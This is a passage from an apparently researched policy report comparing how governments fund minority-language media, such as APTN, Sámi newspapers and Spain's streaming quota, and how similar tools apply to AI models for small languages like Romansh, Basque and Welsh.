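Independent channels have good reason to want this kind of protection. Their income from subscribers fell by 18% between 2018 and 2022, compared with 1% for channels whose owners also distribute television, according to the CRTC's *Individual Discretionary and On-Demand Services*. Part of the difference comes from closures and sales, which helped reduce the number of independent services counted from 74 to 51. Distributors may also have favoured their own channels.

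Compulsory carriage cannot protect APTN from households that cancel television. Distributors lost 6% of their subscribers between 2022 and 2024, and at that pace the losses would offset the three-cent increase within three years. CPAC, a channel that broadcasts Parliament and depends on a similar fee, told the regulator that it could not fulfil its mandate beyond August 2026 without an increase, according to a CRTC (2026) decision. CPAC cancelled two flagship programmes, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *CRTC triples streamers' financial contributions to Canadian content*.

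In May 2026 the CRTC (2026) concluded that these fees no longer provide predictable or sustainable funding. It plans to replace them with a fund, into which media groups with Canadian revenues of C$100 million or more, including streaming services, would pay 1.55% of their audiovisual revenue. The CRTC expects this to raise about as much as the fees do now, so the fund would mainly stop the decline in funding. APTN supported a fund but did not want to have to give away its programmes in exchange. The 2024 order on APTN's carriage and fee ran only to 31 August 2026, but under the new policy distributors must keep carrying such channels and paying for them until the fund is running.

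### A levy that stopped almost as soon as it started

The new fund depends on money from streaming services, which Canada has struggled to collect. The Online Streaming Act (2023) let the CRTC make these services contribute to Canadian programmes. In 2024 the regulator ordered the larger ones to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue, and foreign services challenged the order in court. On 21 May 2026 the CRTC raised the total to 15%. It also lowered the share that private Canadian broadcasters must spend from 30–45% to at least 25%, as Hathout explains in *CRTC mandates 15% contribution on streamers, lowers linear base obligation*.

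Minorities would have received only a small part of this. CRTC (2026), a second policy issued the same day, set a guideline for large companies to devote about 2% of their spending on Canadian programmes to official-language minorities, meaning French speakers outside Quebec and English speakers within it. A service with C$1 billion in Canadian revenue would owe C$150 million, and about C$3 million of that would go to these communities under the guideline. The service could meet most of its obligation with English-language dramas it might have made anyway.

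The 15% rule lasted less than two weeks in practice. The US film and streaming industry association asked the Canadian cabinet to reconsider the policy, and the US ambassador called for it to be scrapped. On 3 June the government told the CRTC to change course and offered the industry C$600 million of public money instead (Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government was considering how much the policy would cost Canadians. The C$600 million is a yearly sum, according to Matabalan (2026), in *Canada’s Government To Adjust Online Streaming Act*.

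By late July the government planned to "eliminate" the contribution requirement (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa to 'eliminate' streamers' CanCon payments, provide government funding instead*). The streaming services then made no new payments by the 31 August deadline (Legree, 2026, *Streamers refuse to make scheduled 'Cancon' payments under Online Streaming Act*). Trade talks with the United States collapsed, which removed one possible reason for the concession, but a court filing showed the plan had not changed (Legree, 2026, *'Nothing further to report'*). A parliamentary committee dominated by the governing Liberals asked the government to keep the payments (Park and Legree, 2026, *Finance committee calls on government to 'strengthen' Online Streaming Act*).

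The government's position in November was unclear. Culture minister Marc Miller insisted that Canada would eventually force streaming companies to pay, but would not say when (Van Dyk's *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay* (2026)). Carney had recently said that a tax on large technology companies wasn't necessary, and his office would not say whether that ruled out streaming payments (The Canadian Press' *Federal government won't clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026)).

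If the streaming services stay exempt, APTN's new fund will have to rely on Canadian companies whose revenue is shrinking. Distributors' revenue fell by an average of 6.1% a year between 2021 and 2025, according to the CRTC's *Annual highlights of the broadcasting sector 2024-2025*. The government could make up the difference instead, and a grant may be steadier than the levy. The *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) of the Indigenous Screen Office, which supports Indigenous film and television, describes the office's first year of permanent federal funding, C$13 million annually, as transformational for the organisation.

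### Spain's catalogue quota

Spain instead regulated what streaming services offer. Its 2022 audiovisual law requires them to reserve 30% of their catalogue for European works. Half of those works must be in Spanish or another official language of Spain, and 40% of that half must be in the regional official languages, mainly Catalan, Basque and Galician. The regional languages must therefore make up 6% of the catalogue, and each must account for at least a tenth of that share. A service with 5,000 titles needs 300 in the regional languages, including at least 30 in Basque.

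Services with more than €50 million in yearly revenue must also spend 5% of it on European works. At least 70% of that money must go to independent productions in Spain's official languages, and 15% of that 70% to works in the regional languages. A service with €500 million in revenue would have to spend €25 million on European works but only about €2.6 million of that on works in regional languages, enough for one or two modest films a year.

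Spain's 6% catalogue quota doesn't apply to Netflix, the best-known service, because under EU law a streaming service follows the catalogue rules of the country where it is established, which for Netflix is the Netherlands. Spain can still make foreign services that target Spanish viewers contribute money. Around the time the law passed, Netflix promised to add more dubbing and subtitles in the three languages, but that commitment is voluntary and Netflix could end it.

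A service that must meet the quota can fill it with old or cheap titles that few people will choose, because the rule covers what is in the catalogue, not what appears on the home screen or how many people watch it. Canada's regulator, the CRTC, wants services to make Canadian and Indigenous work easier to find, but it acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to measure visibility, and it has postponed fixed targets.

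It is therefore unclear how much Spain's law has changed what people watch. Regulators can check how much a company spent and how many titles it offers, but neither number measures viewing. Any increase in Catalan streaming could also be due to 3Cat, the free platform that Catalonia's public broadcaster launched in 2023. Readers of *El Periódico* often chose Catalan when they could get the same newspaper in either language. A 6% quota does not give viewers the same choice, because the new series they want to watch will usually still be unavailable in Catalan.

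### Paying for Sámi newspapers

Norway directly subsidizes newspapers, including two Sámi papers, Ávvir and Ságat, that have been dailies since 2008. Ávvir is published in Northern Sámi, while Ságat is mostly in Norwegian for Sámi readers. Ávvir received NOK 19.8 million in 2021, according to *Endelig tildeling av tilskudd til samiske aviser 2022*, a list of grants from Norway's media authority, Medietilsynet. By 2025 its grant had risen to NOK 24.6 million and Ságat's to NOK 18.0 million, both up about 24% in four years, somewhat faster than prices.

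The two Sámi dailies rely on the state much more than most subsidised papers do. The 156 newspapers in Norway's ordinary subsidy scheme got 16% of their income from it in 2024, according to Medietilsynet's *Norsk medieøkonomi 2020-2024* (2025). The government's consultation paper on the Sámi dailies, *Høringsnotat endringer i forskrift om tilskudd til samiske aviser* (regjeringen.no), gives no percentage but says that grants cover a substantial share of their operating costs. It attributes this to the small market and the cost of translating outside articles and advertisements into Sámi. In its *Høringsuttalelse om tilskudd til samiske aviser* (2020), the publishers' association MBL called both papers completely dependent on the grant and supported a proposed rule that a grant must not exceed a paper's operating costs, which would hardly be necessary if the grants were small. If Ávvir has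 about 1,000 subscribers, the state pays roughly NOK 25,000, or €2,000, a year for each of them.

The grants come from a fixed budget, so each new recipient reduces what the others receive. Besides the two dailies, Norway pays local papers to print pages in Sámi. Medietilsynet's *Endelig tildeling av tilskudd til samiske aviser 2025* shows that the total for these pages rose by 4%, but the two existing recipients each lost about a quarter of their grants because a third paper joined the scheme.

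A paper could also exploit the rules by publishing rarely. In 2018 and 2019, a third Sámi paper applied for the same kind of grant as the dailies. It wrote 95% of its content in Sámi but published only 48 issues a year. The media authority turned it down. Medietilsynet's *Høring endringer i forskrift om tilskudd til samiske aviser* (2020) explains that the rules did not distinguish between dailies and less frequent papers and set no maximum, so a small paper that qualified could have received a disproportionate sum. The refusal protected the dailies but denied support to a paper written almost entirely in Sámi.

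Officials award the grants under published rules and do not judge individual articles. The papers complain mainly about timing. In some years, they did not learn the final amount until December, according to MBL's *Høringsinnspill til forslag til ny forskrift om tilskudd* (2025). An editor who hires a reporter in January may therefore wait almost a year to learn whether the grant will cover the salary.

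A subsidy provided for by law may still go unfunded. Norway's media support law provides for a subsidy to distribute newspapers in Finnmark, the northern region where many Sámi live. The government dropped the subsidy from the 2023 budget despite protests, and the newspaper Ságat accused the state of breaking the law, according to the editors' association Norsk Redaktørforening.

The Norwegian government proposed new rules for Sámi media in 2025. Norsk Journalistlag's *Høring* (2025), a response from the journalists' union, supports the proposal's two aims, a wide range of media for Sámi people and more news in Sámi languages. These aims can conflict. Ságat gives Sámi readers a second daily paper, but a krone spent on it buys much less Sámi-language text than one spent on Ávvir.

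### Swedish newspapers in Finland

About 285,000 people in Finland speak Swedish as their first language, more than ten times as many as speak Sámi in Norway. Several daily papers serve them, funded mostly by subscriptions and advertising. The Finnish state usually gives less than €1 million a year to all minority-language newspapers combined, while Norway gave Sámi papers about €3.8 million in 2025.

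Private wealth also helps. Konstsamfundet, an association that the newspaper owner Amos Anderson founded in 1940, owns Finland's largest Swedish-language daily, Hufvudstadsbladet, and has covered its losses. The government can't cut this money in a difficult year, but the association can decide to stop paying, and readers have no power to vote it out.

Few other minorities could copy this arrangement, because it depends on money that many rich industrialists among Finland's Swedish speakers left to cultural foundations. A foundation that spends 4% of its wealth each year would need more than €50 million to replace Ávvir's annual grant of about €2.1 million.

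### A treaty that lets states choose their duties

Norway, Finland and Spain have ratified the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, a 1992 Council of Europe treaty. Its article on media lets states choose from a list of commitments. A state can promise to ensure that a minority language has at least one radio station and one television channel, or only to encourage broadcasters to offer some programmes in it. For the press, it can promise to help create or maintain a newspaper, or only to encourage the regular publication of articles in the language. It can also agree to cover the additional costs of media that use the language.

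A state that joins the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages chooses which languages to name under the treaty's detailed part. It must accept at least 35 commitments for each one, but only one of them has to concern media. The Charter does not cover dialects of an official language or the languages of migrants, and it would not help an English-speaking group like British Quakers.

Independent experts review each country's reports under the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages and visit the country, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can then make recommendations. Speakers cannot bring a court case under the Charter, and a government that ignores the recommendations faces no fine. The reviews give campaigners an outside authority to cite, which may help where a government cares about its reputation. But a government can promise to encourage a newspaper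 without funding it. The Charter also requires states to respect the independence of the media, so it gives them no power to dictate what private companies publish.

### Which policies lasted

| Policy | Stable income | Editorial independence | Audience reached | Resistance to token compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory carriage (APTN) | Good until households began to cancel television | Good: distributors pay but don't choose the programmes | Available in most homes with cable or satellite; viewing uncertain | Fairly good: distributors cannot avoid the fee but can neglect the channel |
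| Press subsidy (Ávvir and Ságat) | Good from year to year, but confirmed late | Fairly good: published rules, but heavy dependence on the state | Small | Fairly good: depends on rules about language and number of issues |
| Content obligations (Spain) | Varies with each company's revenue and choices | Mixed: streaming services choose which works to fund | Potentially large, but unproven | Poor: cheap or old titles count |
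| Streaming levy (Canada) | Poor: payments stopped | Fairly good when independent funds choose the projects | Unproven | Mixed: money is easy to count, but most can go to majority-language work |

Compulsory carriage and the Norwegian grants have lasted longest. APTN has kept its place in the basic package since 1999, under both Liberal and Conservative governments, and Norway has supported two Sámi dailies since 2008, under governments of the left and the right. In both cases, the money goes to organisations that exist to serve the minority. Spain's quota instead requires companies with other priorities to do a little for each language, which gives them a reason to look for the cheapest way to comply. The government agreed to the quota because it needed a Catalan party's votes to pass its budget, and a later parliament could repeal the quota with an ordinary law.

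The Canadian levy failed without a change of governing party. One Liberal government passed the law, and the next set out to remove the payments. The levy also had stronger opponents than APTN's fee did. The distributors that pay APTN are Canadian companies supervised by the CRTC, and they objected to three cents. The largest streaming services are American, and the US government took up their case during trade negotiations.

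## Which of these instruments are being applied to AI, and with what results?

Governments have been much more willing to fund AI in small languages than to impose obligations on the companies that sell it. They pay for models, text collections, computing time and tests, and a few use their own purchases to get better service. They have rarely required an AI product to work well in a particular language, which would be the counterpart of Spain's catalogue quota.

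### Models built with public money

| Programme | Who builds it, and for whom | Languages | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and Switzerland's supercomputing centre, with federal support | Over 1,000, including Romansh | Version 1.5 released in July 2026 |
| OpenEuroLLM | A consortium of 20 European organisations, partly with EU money | EU official languages and some others | Training data released; the project runs until early 2028 |
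| ALIA | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, for the Spanish government | Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and other European languages | A model with 40 billion parameters, first released in January 2025 |
| AINA | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, for the Catalan government | Catalan | Text, recordings, tests and smaller models |
| Latxa | HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country | Basque | Version 3 released in November 2026, with a public chatbot |

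The Swiss team trained Apertus on openly available data and publishes its parameters, data, code and the charter of principles that guides its answers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, compare the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model less than half that size. On Global-MMLU, the translated exam in 42 languages, Apertus scored 66.5 and Gemma scored 84.7. Gemma also scored higher on questions about Switzerland, with 77.8 to Apertus's 69.8. Apertus trails the best commercial models by even more, as the Maltese scores in the dialogue games showed.

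Romansh is the exception. In a blind test, bilingual raters gave the small version of Apertus 1.5 a score of 77.1 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, the most widely spoken variety of Romansh, up from 51.8 for the previous version. The raters came from the Apertus team and its professional contacts, but Apertus also scored well above Gemma 4 in all six Romansh varieties in an automatic comparison with human translations.

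The new version got worse in some other languages. On the same automatic measure, its score for translating into Cyrillic Serbian fell from 54.9 to 8.2, probably because it now tends to write Serbian in Latin letters. Its Swahili scores fell by about six points and its Icelandic scores by two or three. Even under public ownership, an update can make a model worse in a small language.

The best direct comparison for Basque is in an older paper, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025). Further training on Basque text raised a model's average score on nine Basque tests from about 46% to 59%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 81%. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o because the Basque model had not yet gone through post-training. Supporters of Latxa accept that a gap remains. In *Zertarako nahi dugu Latxa?* ("What do we want Latxa for?", 2026), the translation researcher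 Nora Aranberri Monasterio asks why anyone should develop it when stronger models are available. Part of her answer is that Latxa is already good enough for many questions, so Basque speakers don't always have to rely on Californian companies.

EuroEval, a public ranking of language models for European languages, is the obvious place to compare these programmes' models with commercial ones, but its tests have weaknesses in small languages. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that several of EuroEval's Icelandic tests are machine translations of American ones.

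### Who uses the public models?

Apertus had four million downloads in its first year, but one organisation can download a model many times. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the project's community lead knew of more than a hundred adapted versions and at least 70 outside organisations running Apertus.

The canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office handles personal papers in many languages and needs strong data protection, which is easier to guarantee with a model that runs in-house. The Zurich agency Liip has run Apertus since September 2025 in ZüriCityGPT, its own demonstration assistant for city information, but told Ibrahim that it had not yet used the model for clients. Liip's main concern is that Apertus is more likely than commercial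 models to add claims that its sources do not support.

A model with few users also has little feedback to learn from. The Apertus team has found a partial remedy in the Swiss company Proton, which will pass on feedback that users of its own AI assistant choose to share, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

Berria's *Latxa 3* reports that Latxa's public chatbot had just over 4,000 registered users when version 3 came out. That is about one in 200 Basque speakers, though the new version is only weeks old and its developers have asked the public to use it. Businesses have only begun to build on Latxa. The first application based on it is a website builder that the foundation behind the .eus internet domain presented in October, according to Enpresa Bidea's *BAAI.EUS webgune-sortzailea aurkeztu du Puntueusek* (2026).

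Spain announced two uses for ALIA at its launch: an internal chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure. The announcement is weak evidence that ALIA is being used, and its value to Basque or Galician speakers depends on whether public services use it to serve them.

Several publicly funded EU projects overlap. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model for all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. OpenEuroLLM has similar aims. Slator reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a third model for the 24 languages, adapted from the French open-weight model Mixtral. Some duplication is useful in research, but each team needs its own engineers and computing time. None of these models yet has a known public following in a small language.

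### Why Apertus improved at Romansh

Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers, credits its work with the University of Zurich for the improvement, according to an October article headed *Lia Rumantscha*. The university had built a translation system called Alas for the organisation, and the Apertus team used its training material and research.

In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) explain how they built such a system for Romansh, which has 40,000 to 60,000 speakers. They started with a small translation model from Meta and a modest set of Romansh texts with human translations. They then compared two ways of making more examples with the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, Gemini translated German text into Romansh. In the other, it translated real Romansh into German, using 140 million tokens of text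 collected mostly from websites, news and schoolbooks.

The table shows how closely each system's translations from German matched human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sutsilvan is the smallest variety, with fewer than 2,000 speakers.

| System | Sutsilvan | Average across tests in all six varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.3 | 32.7 |
| Small model, human translations only | 29.2 | 29.2 |
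| Small model, plus Romansh written by Gemini | 12.1 | 26.6 |
| Small model, plus real Romansh | 40.5 | 42.6 |

Training the small model on Romansh written by Gemini made it worse, because Gemini confuses the language's varieties. When Vamvas and colleagues asked Gemini for one variety, Sutsilvan, a language identifier recognised only 17% of the results as Sutsilvan. When trained on real text, the small model clearly outperformed Gemini 3 Pro, and native speakers rated its translations as much more fluent. Gemini's fees for all the data experiments came to about $2,400, which excludes the cost of staff and of writing the original texts.

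Gemini still did better at translating from Romansh into German, and Google's newer models may narrow the small model's lead from German into Romansh. The small model can only translate. But the result shows that real text can matter more than model size, and that the same text can improve several models.

Much of that text exists because earlier public support for Romansh paid for schoolbooks and news. RTR, the Romansh public broadcaster, also supported the translation research. A broadcasting mandate can therefore unintentionally help AI developers decades later.

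### Opening archives

Libraries and broadcasters hold much more good text and speech in small languages than the public web does. Norway's National Library receives a copy of nearly everything published in the country and has digitised most of its collection, but copyright still covers much of the newer material. In a project called Mímir, the library and two universities trained models with and without the copyrighted material to test whether it was worth paying for. The models trained with it did better in Norwegian. Newspapers and non-fiction helped, while fiction did not.

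The library has since made agreements with newspaper publishers to use their archives for training. These agreements only partly help other developers, because the library can release a model trained on the newspapers but not the newspapers themselves. Iceland got around this restriction for books by cutting manuscripts into shuffled fragments, as described earlier.

Other countries have made less progress. Antonijević Ubois (2026) interviewed ten researchers and practitioners in Serbian language technology for *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages through the Lens of Serbian*. They described uncoordinated projects in which several institutions digitised the same works and left others out. Early projects often scanned pages as images without converting them to text, so developers have to convert them before training models on them. The largest open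 collection contains 7 to 9 billion words of Serbian, mostly from the web, including a lot of entertainment, casual talk and daily news.

India's Bhashini programme, launched by the national government in 2022, collects speech and text and offers translation and speech recognition that other public services can build into their apps. It began with the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. That list leaves out Bhili, which has more than ten million speakers, though a separate government programme, Adi Vaani, now covers it. Public data programmes usually choose languages by official status, so they can miss even a widely spoken language that lacks it.

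In Catalonia, AINA has encouraged people to donate recordings of their voices to Common Voice, an open collection run by the Mozilla Foundation. The collection now has about as many hours of Catalan as of English. Any company can use the recordings, which may be one reason commercial products handle Catalan well. But AI companies seldom reveal which collections they train on, so the Catalan government can't easily show taxpayers what their money achieved.

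### Computing time and research grants

Few universities could afford to train a large model on rented processors, so the EU lends researchers time on its supercomputers. Pérez, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Latxa euskarazko hizkuntza-eredua* that training the largest Latxa model would have taken 180 weeks on one processor. They used 256 at once on LEONARDO, a supercomputer in Italy. At the $3 an hour per processor assumed earlier, the run would have cost about $90,000.

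The Latvian company Tilde used the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and European Commission money to train TildeOpen, a model with over 30 billion parameters for 19 European languages. Its tokenizer splits text more evenly across languages than most tokenizers do, which reduces the extra cost of using the model in small languages. The released model only continues text. Tilde had not yet trained it to follow instructions or added safety features, so it needed more work before a school or council could use it. Supercomputer time provides the processors a project needs, but not the native speakers who judge answers or the staff who maintain a product.

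Grants also depend on whether reviewers think a language needs its own technology. One mathematician told Antonijević Ubois that her team had ranked among the top candidates for Serbian government research money in 2021 and 2022 but received nothing. International reviewers had rated the application highly, but she recalled a reviewer explaining, "Serbian is a small language, everyone works in English". Serbian has about 11 million speakers. The team received funding in 2023. Bilingualism can therefore weaken the case for public money as well as the commercial case.

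Even a public supercomputer depends on foreign suppliers. The Swiss used more than 4,000 Nvidia chips to train Apertus, and SATW's *Compliant by design* notes that they were fortunate to buy the chips before the US government restricted exports. Time on the machine is also scarce, and Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, which other scientists could use.

### Governments as customers

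A government can also get better service in a small language by requiring it in contracts. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, proposes in an article for CEPA, an American think tank, that public contracts require AI developers to invest in more languages. A contract is easier to enforce than a partnership announcement because the customer can refuse to pay. But Ticino's choice of Apertus and Iceland's trial of Claude in schools are single purchases, and there is little evidence yet that a general purchasing rule has improved any model.

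Language duties on public bodies could create such demand. In Wales, a 2011 law requires councils and other public bodies to follow Welsh language standards, and many of them must make their websites and apps work fully in Welsh and treat Welsh no less favourably than English. If one of these councils adds a chatbot to its app, the chatbot should therefore work in Welsh too, and the council would need a supplier whose model writes Welsh well. The Welsh Language Commissioner can investigate complaints and impose penalties of up to £5,000.

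The standards bind the council rather than the company that makes the model. A council could respond by not offering a chatbot, or by machine-translating English answers and checking few of them. For software that staff use, the standards typically require a Welsh interface only where one exists, so the council has nothing to provide if the supplier has never made one.

Most Welsh councils are also too small to influence a large AI company alone. A council that bought 2,000 subscriptions at €100 a year would spend €200,000, about the yearly cost of fully supporting a language by the earlier estimate. Together, all 22 councils could offer more than €4 million. A joint contract could require native speakers to test each new version before the councils adopt it, and let the councils keep the old version if the new one fails. This would protect Welsh speakers from the kind of unnoticed decline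 seen in Apertus's Serbian.

### What the law requires of AI companies

The EU AI Act requires providers of general models to document how the models work, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. It does not require the models to perform well in any particular language, so a company can meet all these duties with a model that cannot write Maltese.

The Act affects small languages indirectly, through its rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as programs that rank job applicants. These systems must be suitably accurate, and their training data must be sufficiently representative of the people they will be used on. A program that misread applications in Maltese could therefore break the rules if its maker sold it for use in Malta. The rules protect people from bad decisions but do not entitle them to a good assistant in their own language.

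Quebec's language law comes closer to a direct obligation, requiring software to be available in French unless no French version exists. The exception does little harm to French, because hardly any large company would skip a French version, but the same law for a small language would not require a company to create a version that didn't already exist. The law also covers only availability, not quality.

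A country could go further and ban AI products that do not fully support its language. A company that didn't support the language would then lose all its customers there, including bilingual ones who would have used English. By the earlier estimates, about 160,000 speakers would be enough to pay for full support, compared with 1.6 million when nine in ten customers would stay without it. The company would therefore do better to support the language of a country of 400,000 people than to leave, but it would do better to leave a country of 50,000, about the size of the Faroe Islands.

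The threat may still fail, because companies also consider what other governments would demand if they gave in. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, a country of 40 million people, rather than pay publishers under a new law. If an AI company left Malta rather than improve its model's Maltese, the Maltese would lose a tool that works well in English. The EU could make the threat far more credibly, since no large company would give up 450 million people over one language. But an EU rule would probably cover only the 24 official languages, which do not include Basque, Catalan or Sámi. Wales and the Sámi parliaments could not ban a product by themselves.

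Regulators would also have to define "fully support". If they relied on a published test, companies could train for the test and neglect everything else, much as streaming services can meet a quota with old films.

### How far the comparison with broadcasting holds

Television and AI have similar economics for a small language. Most costs are fixed, most customers also know a larger language, and speakers of the small language benefit when others use it. These similarities justify considering public money for AI, but they don't mean a public model will work as well as a public channel.

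S4C, the Welsh-language channel, offers Welsh-language dramas set in Welsh villages, which viewers can't get from Netflix. But a Basque student who wants help with physics can get it in Basque from either Latxa or ChatGPT, and will probably choose whichever explains it better. Local knowledge gives a public model some advantage, but Gemma's higher score on questions about Switzerland shows that a foreign company can take that advantage away.

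Old programmes also keep their value much longer than old models. S4C can repeat a ten-year-old series, while a two-year-old model is already far behind. An engineer at the Swiss company Artificialy, which works extensively with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. The Apertus team told the software company ti&m that it plans two releases a year. At the time, the model's training data ended in spring 2024, so it didn't cover later laws or elections. A government that builds a model therefore has to keep funding it, or its first investment soon loses most of its value.

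Carriage rules have no close equivalent in AI either. Canada's regulator can guarantee APTN a place in every basic television package by requiring distributors to include it. Latxa doesn't need guaranteed access, since anyone with a phone can already open its website. The closest equivalent to a television slot is being the default assistant on a phone or school computer. Governments choose the default in the schools and offices they run, but Apple and Google largely control it on phones.

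A government can make a difference in AI with far less than a broadcaster's budget, provided that somebody else has already paid for the general model. By the earlier estimate, full support for a language in a general model costs about €190,000, several hundred times less than the roughly £96 million that S4C receives each year.

### Should governments fund a model, or data and tests?

The strongest argument for a public model is independence. In its article on the launch of EuroLLM, the University of Edinburgh warns that relying on large companies' models carries risks such as limited openness and uncertain availability. A company can raise its prices, drop a language or close its service, and a foreign government could force it to do any of these. The people Antonijević Ubois interviewed argue that Serbia's public services handle confidential data and so need a model trained and hosted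 in the country.

Open-weight models weaken this argument. A ministry can run Gemma or DeepSeek on its own computers, and the developer can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded. But the developer can stop releasing new models. A country that had only adapted other people's models would then be stuck with an ageing one. It would also have few people who knew how to train a replacement. SATW counts training such specialists among the main purposes of Apertus.

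Copyright is a more practical reason to train a public model. In Norway, for example, the best text is in newspapers and books that a library may use but not share with other developers. A public model trained on that text gives them some of its benefit.

One argument for data is that it can improve the commercial models most people already use, which helps Basque speakers without asking them to change their habits. Data also outlasts any one model, as the Romansh texts did when they improved first Alas and then Apertus. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared two models that answer questions about images in Basque, one built from Latxa and the other from the general model Llama. Native speakers found the two comparable in 54% of comparisons, and the researchers concluded that a Basque starting model was not necessary. If that holds more widely, a government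 could spend less on keeping its own base model and more on Basque examples.

The main objection is that taxpayers would give valuable material to some of the world's richest companies, which could then charge the same taxpayers for the result. A company may also ignore the data. A few hundred million words are a tiny part of a training run, and outsiders cannot check whether the company used them. A government can reduce this risk by negotiating first, as Iceland did, and it still has the data if the company loses interest.

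For a language with fewer than a million speakers, the evidence favours paying for data and tests, and adapting the best available open-weight model if commercial models fall short. Training a model from scratch makes more sense for a large country or a group of countries that also want research, trained specialists and independence. Switzerland did not build Apertus mainly for Romansh, and adding the language cost comparatively little. A government that trained such a model only to serve one small language would probably be wasting money.

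Tests are the cheapest item and useful with either approach, but they often leave out the languages that need them. OpenGPT-X's *European LLM Leaderboard* covers 21 of the EU's 24 official languages, omitting Irish, Maltese and Croatian. Portugal has started to fill a similar gap for European Portuguese, which developers often neglect in favour of the Brazilian variety. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (Silva, Gomes and Branco, 2026) presents a public ranking that includes tests of safeguards and Portuguese culture. By the earlier estimate, having native speakers rate four new versions of a model costs about $15,000 a year. At that rate, Ireland and Malta could each test ten leading models for $150,000 a year, publish the results, and use them to decide which model to buy and whether a public one would be better.
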